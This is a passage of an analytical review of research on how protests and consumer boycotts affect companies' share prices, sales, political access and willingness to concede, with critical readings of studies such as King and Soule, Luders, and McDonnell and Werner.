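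King and Soule's strongest statistical evidence was for protest duration, which they had included only as a control. Protests lasting more than a day were associated with returns about 3.8 points lower. Share prices also fell further at larger companies.

Neither the size of the protest, the number of groups sponsoring it, nor a boycott had a statistically significant effect. Larger protests tended to be followed by larger falls, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The average protest had about 90 participants, so the study provides little evidence about very large crowds. King and Soule found the boycott result surprising and suggested that investors had learned that boycotts seldom change what people buy. But only 7% of the protests, about 18, came with a boycott. With so few cases, a boycott would have needed to change the return by more than 4 points for the effect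 to be significant, and few boycotts are likely to do that.

### Why boycott studies disagree

The first event studies of boycotts seemed to show clear damage. In 1986 Stephen Pruitt and Monroe Friedman examined 21 consumer boycotts and found significant falls in the targets' share prices after the announcements, with an average loss of more than $120m in market value. In 1997 Paul Koku, Aigbe Akhigbe and Thomas Springer reported that companies facing boycotts or threats of boycotts had gained value on average. (King's 2011 article on boycotts lists their work among the studies that found falls, which is a mistake.)

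Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) studied the long campaign to make companies and investors withdraw from apartheid South Africa, one of the most prominent campaigns of its time. They found that the political and shareholder pressure had little discernible effect on the value of companies with business there. Marc Epstein and Karen Schnietz (2002) studied the protests and failed trade talks at the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle. They found that share prices fell among large companies in industries that environmentalists had criticised.

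Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. In King's later sample of boycotts, share prices fell by an average of about half a percent over two days, with a spread of 3.6 points between companies. If those figures are typical, more than a quarter of samples of 21 boycotts would show an average gain. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gain that Koku and colleagues reported, which was statistically significant.

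A boycott announcement can also contain good news for shareholders. King suggests that some boycotts draw attention to practices that activists dislike but investors welcome, such as keeping labour costs low. Shares could also rise if investors had feared something worse, for example when activists who have been in a dispute with a company for months announce a boycott that looks weak.

South Africa differs because the pressure built up over years. By the time a legislature or pension fund acted, investors could already have adjusted share prices, and an event study only measures how prices react to new information. Many multinational companies also did only a small part of their business in South Africa, so even losing it would barely have changed their value.

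The Seattle study covers hundreds of companies over the same few days. Share prices within an industry tend to move together, so the study has far fewer independent observations than companies. The trade talks also collapsed, so an exporter's shares might have fallen because investors expected less trade, whatever they thought of the protesters.

### Boycotts in the news

King's 2011 study examined why some boycotts do more damage than others. Research assistants searched five national newspapers for boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found 133, some of them against several companies. Religious groups started nearly a quarter of them, and the next largest group concerned racial discrimination. After King dropped cases with missing data or other company news, 177 pairs of a boycott and a target company remained.

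King measured market disruption by the abnormal return on the day of the announcement and the day after. The average was −0.46%, which he reports as significant at the 5% level. The spread he gives implies a test statistic of about −1.7, so this average too passes only a one-tailed test. Large companies lost more, while companies with spare cash lost less, as did companies that Fortune magazine ranked as admired, at least at first. Nothing about the boycott itself, including the size of the sponsoring group, a public demonstration or a celebrity's support, made a significant difference to how investors first reacted.

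For mediated disruption, he counted the further articles that the five newspapers ran over the next six months, or until the company conceded. The average was only 0.6 articles, and the maximum was six. The campaigners' choices did affect this coverage. Boycotts sponsored by large organisations received over ten times as much of it as those of informal groups, and a celebrity's support roughly quadrupled it.

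King then tested whether share-price falls and newspaper coverage reinforce each other. Each extra point that the share price initially fell was associated with about 10% more coverage later, but the evidence for this was weak. To test the other direction, he measured the abnormal return around each later day on which a newspaper reported the boycott. The return was between 0.5 and 0.7 points lower for each article that had already appeared.

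*Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary by King's own business school, Kellogg, misreports the paper's result as an average fall of 0.7% for every day of national coverage. King calculates that, with all variables at their averages, another day of coverage was associated with a rise of 0.37%. Only boycotts that had already attracted a lot of coverage were associated with falls, and moving from average to maximum coverage lowered the predicted return by 2.77 points.

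Few boycotts attracted that much coverage, so this result must depend mostly on a handful of them. Those boycotts may also have been hurting the companies for reasons other than the coverage. If more customers were joining or more embarrassing facts were emerging, reporters would write more and investors would sell more, even if investors never read the articles.

King's main illustration is Disney. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group with over a million members, boycotted the company over its record of hiring Latino executives. A Los Angeles county supervisor endorsed the boycott, and all the main newspapers in the study covered it. Sales stayed strong, but the shares fell 3.48% below their expected level. Disney later announced that it would promote eight Latinos to senior positions, and the group ended the boycott. The sequence fits King's argument, but a single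 company's share price can easily move three or four points from its expected level without a boycott. King contrasts Disney with the clothing company Benetton, which a parents' group boycotted in 2000 for using death-row inmates as models in its advertisements. The group couldn't keep the story in the press, and Benetton's brand suffered little harm.

### Environmental risk and recent work on NGO campaigns

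Abnormal returns show that investors changed their minds, but not why. In 2012 King and the sociologist Ion Bogdan Vasi tried to measure one of the steps between activism and its financial effects. Using data on environmental activism against US companies from 2004 to 2008, they studied perceived environmental risk, meaning how likely outsiders thought a company's practices were to cause an environmental failure that would hurt it financially. Activism by people with a direct stake in the company, such as shareholders, raised its perceived risk, and companies with higher perceived risk tended to perform worse financially afterwards.

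They report this effect for pressure from insiders of this kind, not from outside groups. An outside campaign may therefore affect a company's value mainly when it gets shareholders involved, as eventually happened at Cracker Barrel.

Newer studies can draw on much larger records of campaigns. SIGWATCH, a consultancy that sells data on activism, tracks what thousands of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) publish and do. *The Role of Non-Governmental Organisations in Corporate Governance* (Selmani Herab, 2025) uses SIGWATCH's records of 28,602 campaigns against US companies between 2011 and 2023. More than half of the campaigns concerned the environment, and almost half targeted 20 companies. The study is a year-by-year comparison of companies, not an event study, and tests whether boards dismiss chief executives more often, or pay them less, when NGOs have targeted the company.

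Selmani Herab finds that chief executives were paid less and were more likely to be forced out when NGOs campaigned against their companies, but the draft overstates both effects. It reports a 3.1% cut in pay for every 1% increase in campaigns. Both quantities are in logarithms, so the cut is really about 0.03%. The draft also reports that a forced dismissal was 10.9 points more likely in years when NGOs targeted a company. That would be an enormous effect, since boards dismissed a chief executive in only 3.3% of all the company-years in the data, but the same mistake inflated it from a tenth of a point.

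The paper is also an unfinished draft. The abstract claims to establish that campaigns cause these changes, with a test based on state laws that protect critics from lawsuits meant to silence them, but the section for that test is blank. Without it, the results could mean that badly run companies attract both NGO campaigns and angry boards.

Two earlier papers that Selmani Herab cites are more relevant to share prices. Brendel and colleagues found in 2024 that companies' stock returns fell after NGOs accused them of exaggerating their environmental or social record, and that the companies then cut their carbon emissions. That would connect a market reaction to a change in conduct, which King and Soule didn't try to do. Fioretti and colleagues, also in 2024, found that NGOs are more likely to target companies on the dates of their annual shareholder meetings, and that the targeted companies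 receive more shareholder resolutions the following year. This timing complicates event studies because companies often release other news at these meetings.

### What a fall in the share price says about concessions

Under the bargaining models, a larger fall in a company's share price may not mean that the disruption cost is higher or that the company is more likely to concede, because the price also depends on how investors think the company will respond.

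A campaign that wins a concession can reduce a company's value by less than one that fails. For example, again with invented numbers, a campaign would cost one company $50m if it refused, while conceding would cost it $10m. Investors expect it to concede, so its value falls by about $10m. A second company would lose $30m from a campaign, but conceding would cost it $200m. Investors expect it to refuse, so its value falls by $30m.

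A fall in the share price is therefore an estimate of the smaller of the two costs, at least if investors expect managers to choose sensibly. It can understate the threat, most of all when the threat is about to work. A price that doesn't fall is equally hard to interpret, because investors might think the campaign is harmless or might have expected it for months.

Both studies also measured prices over short windows. King's ended the day after the announcement, and King and Soule's ended five days after the protest, so the results don't show whether the price recovered the next week. This matters because a manager who expects the price to recover has less reason to give in. King and Soule chose not to follow prices for longer because too much else happens to a company over several months, including its own response to the protest.

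A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling new shares, and it reduces the value of the shares its managers own, although it doesn't take cash out of the company. These effects give managers reasons to care, but they would matter much more to a company about to raise capital than to one buying back its own shares.

In an appendix, King tests directly whether companies whose shares fell were more likely to concede within six months. They were somewhat more likely to, though again the result passes only a one-tailed test. When King adds the amount of news coverage to the analysis, coverage predicts concessions and the share-price fall is no longer significant. He takes this as a sign that the fall was mostly a product of the coverage. But to two decimal places, the estimated effect of the fall is 0.10 with a margin of error of 0.06 in both versions, so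 the result only moved from just inside the significance threshold to just outside it. The table also shows the model fitting worse after coverage is added. Adding a variable to the same model and data can't worsen the fit, so the table probably contains an error.

King's 2008 study of boycotts found that news coverage predicted concessions but share-price falls did not. If that is right, managers may give in because they dislike the publicity, and investors' reactions may have little effect on their decision.

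## What campaigns cost firms in sales and government access

Researchers have studied what customers bought and how politicians treated the company to measure the losses campaigns actually cause, not only those investors expect. Managers notice these losses whatever happens to the share price, so the losses may have more influence on the decision to concede. The fullest attempt to explain concessions by such losses concerns businesses in the American South around 1960, when activists made much the same demand of many kinds of company at once.

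### Southern businesses under civil rights protest

A Southern shopkeeper who refused to serve black customers at the lunch counter risked sit-ins and a boycott, but by serving them he risked losing white customers and perhaps provoking the Ku Klux Klan. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, the political scientist Joseph Luders (2012) asks how local civil rights movements won anything when white opinion was so hostile. He compares what a target would lose from continued protest (the disruption cost) with what it would lose by giving in (the concession cost). He makes the same comparison for third parties, such as white customers or bankers, who could raise either cost for the target.

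The bargaining models depend only on which cost is larger. Luders also considers whether each cost is high or low, which gives four responses:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodates: settles early | Vacillates: negotiates, delays, changes its mind |
| **Low disruption cost** | Conforms: does what other local businesses do | Resists |

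The bargaining models treat a department store that would lose $100,000 whether it concedes or resists the same as a barber who would lose $100 either way, because each business's two costs are equal. In this scheme, the department store wavers and the barber follows local custom.

Downtown variety and department stores were among the first to concede. They sold to black customers at every counter except the one that served lunch, so a boycott put far more revenue at risk than the lunch counter earned. Soule (2021), a set of slides on protest and companies, cites an estimate by Woolworth's that the 1960 sit-ins halved its profits. That seems too high for a national chain, so the estimate probably covers only the stores where people protested. Stores could also reduce the cost of conceding by acting together. Several in Nashville opened their lunch counters to black customers on the same day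 in May 1960, so white customers who objected had few other places to go.

Restaurants that served only white people had no black customers to lose, and some of their customers valued segregation. Many of these restaurants stayed segregated until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed the practice.

Developers and bankers did not depend on lunch-counter sales, but they needed outside investment, which street violence could scare away. In Birmingham, the real-estate magnate Sidney Smyer led the business elite towards integration during the 1963 boycott, while saying he was still a segregationist. *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, an article by the historian Kevin Young reprinted by ArcaMax, describes Smyer's role. Young (2024) concludes that boycotts in Montgomery, Birmingham and many smaller places won because they hurt white business owners directly.

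### Were the costs inferred from the outcome?

No business kept accounts of what disruption cost it, so Luders (2012), in *Local Struggles*, reconstructs the costs through case studies of particular towns, asking how each target added them up and what it expected third parties to do. A historian using this method may decide that a protest must have hurt a store because the store conceded, or can't have hurt it much because the store held out. That reasoning would be circular, and the theory would fit any outcome.

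The owners' statements at the time are useful but limited evidence of why they desegregated, because a merchant who had just done so had to explain himself to angry white neighbours, and "the boycott left me no choice" was a good excuse. Smyer's remark about still being a segregationist may have served the same purpose.

A better test uses facts that a researcher could establish before the protest began, such as the kind of business and the black share of its customers. Black passengers made up about 75% of Montgomery's public-transport riders, so a researcher could have predicted in 1955 that a bus boycott would be expensive. The company tried to end segregation in the spring of 1956 but didn't succeed, because the city went to court to stop it. The boycott ended that December, after the Supreme Court ruled bus segregation unconstitutional. Disruption costs predict little about whether a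 target will concede when the law forbids it to.

Comparisons between towns support the theory better. Southern businesses desegregated more often where black residents had economic leverage, which a researcher can estimate without knowing who conceded. They also desegregated more often where opposition was weak and political conditions were favourable, as expected if concession costs also mattered. Luders's *Conclusion* (2012) claims only that the relative size of the two costs generally predicts how a target responds. That seems about right for businesses that had much more to lose one way than the other. It is less useful for the vacillators, because when both costs are high, a small error in estimating either can reverse the prediction.

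### What shoppers bought

Most modern companies sell to people scattered across a country, so their managers can't observe a boycott directly. Researchers therefore look for its effects in supermarket scanner records, panels of households that report their purchases, or vehicle registrations. The difficult part is estimating what people would have bought without the boycott.

Studies disagree about whether the 2003 American boycott reduced sales of French wine. Early that year, France opposed the American plan to invade Iraq, and American commentators called for a boycott of French goods. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie (2009), in *Consumer Boycotts*, used weekly supermarket sales and estimated that the boycott cut sales of French wine by 26% at its peak and by 13% over about six months. Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of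 2003*, found no effect, noting that sales had been declining for years and always drop after the winter holidays.

In a hypothetical case, shops sell 1,000 bottles a week in December and 700 in March of an ordinary year, and sales are falling by 10% a year. Sales of 630 bottles a week the following March would be 37% lower than in December, but exactly what one would expect without a boycott.

Sonal Pandya and Rajkumar Venkatesan's *French Roast* (2016) avoided some of this problem by looking beyond wine. It found that supermarket brands that sounded French lost market share during the dispute. This makes it more likely that the boycott was real, though modest and temporary. It also suggests that some shoppers punished brands with no connection to the French government.

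In the summer of 2011, organisers on Facebook urged Israelis to stop buying cottage cheese, a staple whose price had risen steeply since the government lifted price controls in 2006. Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel (2017), in *Consumers' Activism*, estimated that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott, which implies a loss of about 23% of sales. Prices fell immediately and were still low six years later. Shoppers also became more willing to switch brands over price, but this didn't fully explain the lower prices. Hendel and colleagues take the unexplained part as a sign that producers feared further public anger and a return to regulation.

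In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells beans and other Latin American foods in the United States, praised President Trump at the White House. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", buying Goya products to show support. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu (2023), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, examined household purchases and found that Goya's sales rose by 22%. The rise disappeared within three weeks. Much of it came from first-time buyers in heavily Republican counties, who mostly didn't buy again. On social media, however, posts for the boycott had outnumbered posts for the buycott. Liaukonytė and colleagues found no sign that Latino households, Goya's main customers, bought less.

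*Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024), by the same three researchers, examines the boycott's effect on sales. In April 2023 the beer's owner, Anheuser-Busch, sent a personalised can to the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney, who posted a video about it. Conservatives called a boycott, and over the next three months sales were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years. Sales fell more in Republican counties than in Democratic ones and had not recovered by the end of the year. Modelo replaced Bud Light as the country's best-selling beer.

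Tesla's losses are the largest of the five and the hardest to attribute to a campaign. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Kenneth Gillingham, Matthew Kotchen, James Levinsohn and colleagues (2025) used monthly vehicle registrations by US county to compare how sales changed in more and less Democratic counties after October 2022, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter and became more openly partisan. They estimate that without this effect Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars by April 2025, an increase of 67 to 83%. They also estimate that the effect raised other makers' sales of electric and hybrid cars by 17 to 22%.

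The organised protests outside Tesla showrooms began only in February 2025, so they can't account for most of that loss. It came from buyers who disliked Musk and mostly acted on their own. Rival carmakers were also launching electric models in those years, and their most likely customers lived in the same Democratic counties, so part of the estimated loss could be due to ordinary competition that the method failed to remove.

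### Why some boycotts cut sales and others did not

The five cases differ in how easily customers could switch, who could see them switch, and what the company could have done to end the boycott.

| Boycott | Sales compared with no boycott | How long it lasted | Switching | Who saw the choice | What would have ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French wine, 2003 | Between no change and 13% lower | About six months | Easy | Guests | A change in French foreign policy |
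| Cottage cheese, 2011 | About 23% lower at the start | Until prices fell | Fairly easy | Facebook users | A lower price |
| Goya, 2020 | 22% higher | Under three weeks | Hard for regular customers | Few people | Perhaps an apology |
| Bud Light, 2023 | About 28% lower | At least the rest of the year | Very easy | Other drinkers | Unclear |
| Tesla, to April 2025 | 40 to 45% lower | Two and a half years | Easy when buying a new car | Neighbours and other drivers | Musk leaving politics or the company |

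Ease of switching fits the pattern best, but it can't be the whole explanation. Bud Light is close to its rivals in taste and price and is sold on the same shelf, while a household that has cooked with Goya products for years has fewer good substitutes. Wine was also easy to replace, yet any fall in its sales was smaller and shorter.

Boycotts probably also reduce sales more when other people can see which brand a customer buys, as Baron's theory suggests. Friends are likely to comment when someone orders a Bud Light in a bar, and neighbors can see a car parked outside a house for years, but few people see which brand of beans someone keeps at home.

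The effect on sales also depends on whether the angry people are the company's customers. Many Bud Light drinkers were conservative, and many likely buyers of electric cars were liberal. The Goya boycott failed to persuade most of the company's regular customers. With five cases and several explanations, no one can say how much each contributed. Researchers also tend to study famous boycotts, so we can learn little about ordinary ones from these figures.

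A clear demand seems to have made little difference to the sales lost, but it gave the company a way to end the boycott. Israel's dairies could cut their prices, and did. Anheuser-Busch could not undo having sent Mulvaney a can of beer, and trying to distance itself from her angered liberal customers without winning back those who had left. Timothy Werner, a political scientist at the University of Texas, discussed a similar problem with Brooks in *Business, Boycotts, and Backroom Politics*. The department-store chain Nordstrom faced calls for a boycott when it dropped the fashion line of Trump's daughter Ivanka, and its only possible concession was to resume stocking clothes that lost it money. A boycott can therefore be very expensive for a company without giving it any reason to change its conduct.

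### Anti-sweatshop campaigns in the 1990s

Purchase records are most useful when a boycott starts on a known date, but the anti-sweatshop campaigns lasted for years and accused many clothing companies of relying on factories with low pay and dangerous conditions. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *How does "naming and shaming" by Social Movements influence corporations?* (2014) describes Tim Bartley and Curtis Child's study of how these campaigns affected US firms between 1993 and 2000. To estimate the effect on sales, they used fixed-effects regressions, which compare each company with itself in other years. Lasting differences between companies, such as size, therefore don't distort the result, but it can still be distorted if a company is going out of fashion just as activists target it.

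Bartley and Child found that sales fell only at specialised clothing and footwear brands, according to Ohio State University's *Study finds why some firms are named and shamed by activists*. Shoppers may have found it easier to connect a factory with a shoe brand than with a general retailer. Soule puts the fall in sales at 4.7% and presents it as an effect of the campaigns in general, although Bartley and Child found it in only part of the industry. A fall of that size is serious for a company with thin profit margins, but it is much smaller than Bud Light's.

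Share prices also fell, by about 1.5% according to Soule, and Ohio State University describes the damage as lasting "at least for a while". The campaigns changed specialist ratings of corporate responsibility, which some investors use to decide which companies to avoid. Companies with a good reputation lost a little of it, but executives' rankings of companies stayed roughly the same.

A campaign needs to persuade far fewer people when the buyers are institutions rather than individual shoppers. Soule reports that Fruit of the Loom lost $50m in sales during a boycott in 2009 over its closure of a factory in Honduras. Universities had licensed their names and logos to Russell Athletic, one of the company's brands, and students persuaded a hundred administrators to cancel the licences.

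Meeting the activists' demands was expensive too. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* measures something close to this cost at factories in Indonesia. It compares wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or sectors before and after the campaigns started. Real wages rose a great deal at the targeted firms, while their profits and investment fell. Smaller plants became more likely to close, though the researchers found no significant effect on employment. If contractors owned the plants, they bore some of that cost, much as boat owners bore part of the cost of StarKist's promise.

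### Whether politicians keep their distance

Companies also depend on politicians, who have reputations to protect. Mary-Hunter McDonnell, a management scholar, and Timothy Werner tested whether boycotts make politicians avoid the targeted companies. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner 2015), an early version of this work, concerns political action committees (PACs), funds through which a US company's managers, staff and shareholders give to candidates under the company's name. A politician who no longer wants the connection can return the money.

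McDonnell and Werner searched six large American newspapers from 1990 to 2007 and found 213 boycotts against 253 listed companies, of which 203 had complete financial data. They matched each with a company in the same industry that had not been boycotted and was similar in size and in its place in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies. They then tested whether the boycotted companies changed more than their matches between the quarter before the boycott and the quarter after it. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as an approaching election.

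The share of contributions that politicians refunded rose by 1.6 percentage points more for boycotted companies than for matched companies. Politicians had been refunding about 2.2% of the boycotted companies' contributions, so McDonnell and Werner describe the effect as a doubling. But their regression implies that the boycotted companies' share rose by only about 0.7 points, while the matched companies' share fell by about 0.9 points.

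McDonnell and Werner expected refunds to decline over time because election campaigns were becoming more expensive, which made it harder for candidates to return money. But a gradual trend can't cut refunds by a third every six months, so part of the fall at the matched companies was probably chance. The 1.6-point effect is barely statistically significant.

The amounts were also tiny. The boycotted companies' PACs gave an average of about $24,000 in the quarter before the boycott, and 1.6% of that is less than $400. It matters more that some politicians no longer wanted the company's name on their list of donors, even though candidates rarely turn money down. In McDonnell and Werner's chart of the following year, the gap between the two groups narrowed but did not close.

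Companies also gave less in political contributions after a boycott. McDonnell and Werner's draft reports a fall of 1.6%, but its table gives a coefficient of −0.5 for the logarithm of contributions, which would mean a fall of about 39%. The 1.6 may be a copying error from the result on refunds. The 39% estimate also depends on how negative quarterly totals were handled, since negative numbers have no logarithm.

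They then divided the boycotted companies into groups. The table shows the extra share of contributions refunded in each group, in percentage points, relative to the matched companies.

| Boycotted companies | Extra refunds | Other boycotted companies | Extra refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two newspaper articles about the boycott | 3.4 | One article | 1.1 |
| Issue on Gallup's list of the country's most important problems | 2.1 | Issue not on the list | 0.7 |
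| Boycott named the parent company | 2.0 | Boycott named a subsidiary or brand | 0.8 |
| Not in *Fortune*'s ranking | 2.9 | In the ranking | 0.9 |
| Unregulated industry | 1.8 | Regulated industry | 0.8 |
| No prosocial claims in the next six months | 2.1 | At least one such claim | 1.2 |
| Conceded | 2.4 | Did not concede | 0.8 |

In the first six rows, the effect in the left-hand group is statistically significant and the effect in the right-hand group is not. McDonnell and Werner take this as evidence that each feature matters. But a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, and a rough calculation from their margins of error suggests that none of the seven differences is significant. The result for news coverage is among the more believable, because politicians have little to fear from a boycott that voters haven't heard about. About 70%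 of the boycotts appeared in a single article each.

McDonnell and Werner had predicted that conceding would reassure politicians, but the last row shows that companies that conceded received more refunds. They suggest that a concession may confirm the activists' accusations. Another possible explanation is that companies concede to the boycotts that have hurt them most. In this sample, the companies that conceded had also received more coverage. If conceding does lead politicians to distance themselves, companies have one less reason to concede.

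### Hearings and contracts

The published version of the study also found that boycotted companies received fewer invitations to testify before Congress and won fewer government contracts, according to Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses*. The result on hearings is surprising, since lawmakers might be expected to summon a company in trouble more often. Companies usually want these invitations because a hearing lets them make their case to the people writing the rules.

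McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that boycotted companies lost an average of roughly $167m in federal contracts in a single quarter. That can't be typical, because the targets she names include Nike, and a shoe company hardly sells that much to the federal government in a quarter. A few large contractors must account for most of the average, and their awards rise and fall sharply for many other reasons. She also said that the increase in refunds came mainly from Democrats. Her explanation is that people already associate Republicans with big business, so ties to a company in trouble embarrass them less.

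All three measures may partly reflect the scandal that provoked the boycott. McDonnell and Werner matched companies on industry, size and status, but not on whether they had just been in a scandal. In one of their own examples, politicians came under pressure to return contributions from Goldman Sachs because the US financial regulator had sued the bank for allegedly deceiving investors, not because of a boycott.

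Companies also find other ways to keep their influence. Werner told Brooks about a second study, in which he and McDonnell found that boycotted companies moved towards lobbying, which at the time required only vague disclosure every six months. The companies' PACs gave less to candidates, but their chief executives gave more of their own money, as did people with the same surname and address, presumably relatives. The companies therefore lost less access than the refunds suggest. Activists also became less able to check which politicians a company supports, because they rely on public records.

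## Which campaigns win concessions

Few of these losses would ruin a company, yet companies give in to boycotts fairly often. About 25% of the boycotts in King's 2011 study, which covered 1990 to 2005, won a concession, according to the Kellogg School. In a later panel, about 22% of 210 boycotts did.

King's earlier work on the same newspapers and years suggests a higher rate. A Kellogg summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports that 53 of 144 companies (37%) conceded. The two studies probably counted different things. The 2011 study had 189 targets because some boycotts named several companies, and 53 concessions would be 28% of those. King wrote in 2011 only that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win something.

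### What King counted as a concession

King counted a concession when a company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised, within six months, to meet their demands. In May 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement soon afterwards and said it would raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. In 1990 Christian Leadership for Responsible Television boycotted Burger King over the programmes it sponsored. After two months Burger King bought newspaper advertisements defending its support for "traditional American values on television", which King treats as protecting the company's image, not as a direct concession.

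StarKist's dolphin-safe pledge would count as a refusal under the six-month rule because it came two years after the boycott call. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change*, which describes later research by King and others, says that companies may ignore activists for years and still eventually do what they asked, sometimes because a symbolic reform grows into a real one. A longer window would therefore raise the success rate, but it would also credit boycotts with changes that companies made for other reasons.

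The rule also doesn't track whether companies keep their promises. Toyota could withdraw an advertisement in a day, and anyone could check that it had, but spending more with minority-owned suppliers would take years. A researcher who stops counting after six months can't know whether it happened.

Researchers can sometimes measure companies' conduct instead. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026; first version 2021) examines companies that investors had pressed about the environment. The companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions, mostly by spending on pollution reduction rather than changing what they produced. The spending hurt their financial performance, so this is also one of the few studies to measure what a concession costs. But these activists were shareholders, and groups that call boycotts usually lack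 that standing.

### Boycotts that never reach the newspapers

King found boycotts by searching newspapers for the word "boycott," so the sample omits boycotts the papers didn't cover and campaigns that avoid the word, such as the Rainforest Action Network's. It also omits companies without publicly traded shares and companies that gave in quietly before anyone called a boycott.

King's defence is that a boycott nobody hears about can't disrupt a company, so researchers can learn little from it about how disruption works. That is reasonable for his purpose, but an activist who wants to know her odds can't tell in advance whether a national newspaper will cover her boycott. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) gives a sense of how many boycotts newspapers miss. It compares the 213 boycotts in McDonnell and Werner's newspaper sample, which spans 18 years, with the number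 that one online campaign against Donald Trump's business ties, #GrabYourWallet, had started in about 200 days. If most unreported boycotts fail, the success rate for all boycotts is well below a quarter.

Newspapers may also distort the rate among the boycotts they do report. An editor might ignore a small group's boycott until a large company gives in to it. King's sample would then include that success and omit similar boycotts that failed.

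### News coverage and a falling reputation

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, is the main attempt to explain which boycotts win. Sociologists developed the political mediation model to explain when protest changes government policy. It holds that protesters seldom force a change by themselves, and succeed mostly when circumstances have already made officials easier to move. King applied the same idea to companies and made several predictions:

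- A boycott threatens a company's sales and its reputation, and the threat reaches managers mainly through news coverage.
- A company that has recently lost sales or reputation is easier to influence.
- Coverage has more effect on a company that has recently suffered one of these losses.

Companies that received heavy coverage were more likely to concede, and coverage had a larger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. To illustrate with invented numbers, heavy coverage might raise the chance of a concession from 20% to 35% at a company with a steady reputation, and from 20% to 55% at one whose reputation had declined. Earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant difference, even when the boycott received coverage.

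King concludes that managers see a boycott mainly as a threat to their company's reputation. Abito and colleagues assume that reputation has diminishing returns, which would explain why a recent decline in reputation matters.

But a company's reputation may have declined recently because it did something wrong. A scandal attracts reporters and gives managers more reason to make amends, with or without a boycott. The sample is also small. Only some of the 53 concessions came from companies with a recent decline, so a few cases could change the estimate of how coverage and reputation combine. The finding that coverage matters on its own is firmer.

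The appendix on concessions in King's 2011 study uses the same definition and many of the same kinds of boycott, so it is a useful check, though not an independent one. Its table gives a coefficient of 0.07 for each additional newspaper report, but it is unclear how to interpret this number. King labels the method a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes whose coefficients are not percentages. If that label is right, each additional report raised the chance of a concession by about 2 percentage points for a company that started with a one-in-four chance of conceding.

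However, the standard errors in the table are a third or less of what a probit on 177 cases would normally produce. They look like those of an ordinary linear regression, in which 0.07 would mean 7 percentage points. That reading doesn't fit the whole table either, because it would make subsidiaries 117 percentage points more likely to concede, which is impossible. The table is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

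King stopped counting articles once a company conceded, so companies that gave in quickly had less time to accumulate them. This should have made coverage look less effective than it was, which strengthens the result somewhat. But reporters write more about serious accusations, and managers may respond to the accusation rather than the articles. King also found that companies were just as likely to concede whether the coverage was favourable or unfavourable to them. He interprets this to mean that all coverage of a boycott is bad for its target, even when it includes the company's side.

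In *Do Boycotts Work* (2017), from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, King said the best predictor of a boycott's success was media coverage, "not how many people sign onto a petition or how many consumers it mobilizes". His 2011 analysis didn't measure petition signatures or consumer participation, so it doesn't support this comparison.

### Who calls the boycott, and against how many companies

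In the same 2011 analysis, boycotts endorsed by a public figure, such as a politician, film actor or business leader, won concessions more often. Adding news coverage to the analysis reduced this effect only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.27, so the extra coverage that famous supporters attract can't be the main explanation. When a mayor or an executive endorses a boycott, managers may see that people they deal with have sided with the activists. Public figures may also be easier to recruit to a cause that is already winning.

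The Kellogg School reports that the larger and better organised the sponsor, the more likely a boycott is to succeed. But in King's study, organisations with at least 4,000 members did better than the others only before he accounted for newspaper coverage. Once he did, only small organisations, with 50 to 399 members, did significantly worse than the large ones. Informal groups with fewer than 50 members, or no membership at all, did about as well as organisations with several hundred or a few thousand. King also found that newspapers cover large organisations more, which may largely explain why they win more often. The difference between small organisations and informal groups may be chance, since it is hard to see why a group of 200 people should do worse than a group of 20.

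Boycotts against several companies at once did worse than boycotts against one, but the opposite seems true of environmental requests. *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action* (Charles Eesley and Michael Lenox, 2006) covers more than 600 actions by groups in the United States between 1971 and 2003. Secondary stakeholders are people who affect a company without having a regular business relationship with it, unlike its customers, staff or investors.

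Eesley and Lenox started from a theory that managers attend to a group according to its power, its legitimacy and the urgency of its claim. Earlier researchers had treated these as managers' perceptions, while Eesley and Lenox judged how much a group mattered by what the company did. They also argued that power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the group, the request and the company together, not on the group alone. The Rainforest Action Network, for example, had little power over Boise Cascade but a great deal over Home Depot.

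*What drives firm response to stakeholders* (2014), a research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, closely follows this framework. It reports that companies responded more readily to groups with more money, to requests on issues the public considered legitimate, and to requests that a group had made of several companies.

The two results on multiple targets may both be right, because requests and boycotts work differently. A company asked to change alongside its rivals gives up less by agreeing, as when the Nashville stores desegregated together. But a boycott of ten companies divides the activists' effort and gives reporters no single company to blame. Some of the boycotts in King's study were little more than lists of companies. Life Decisions International, for example, routinely boycotted companies that had donated to reproductive-rights organisations, and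 a company on such a list might never notice.

A boycott of several companies can still succeed if each company can concede cheaply. After sexual harassment allegations against the Fox News host Bill O'Reilly, activists called on companies to stop advertising on his programme, and UT News counts the boycott as a success. The advertisers could move their commercials to another programme at little cost.

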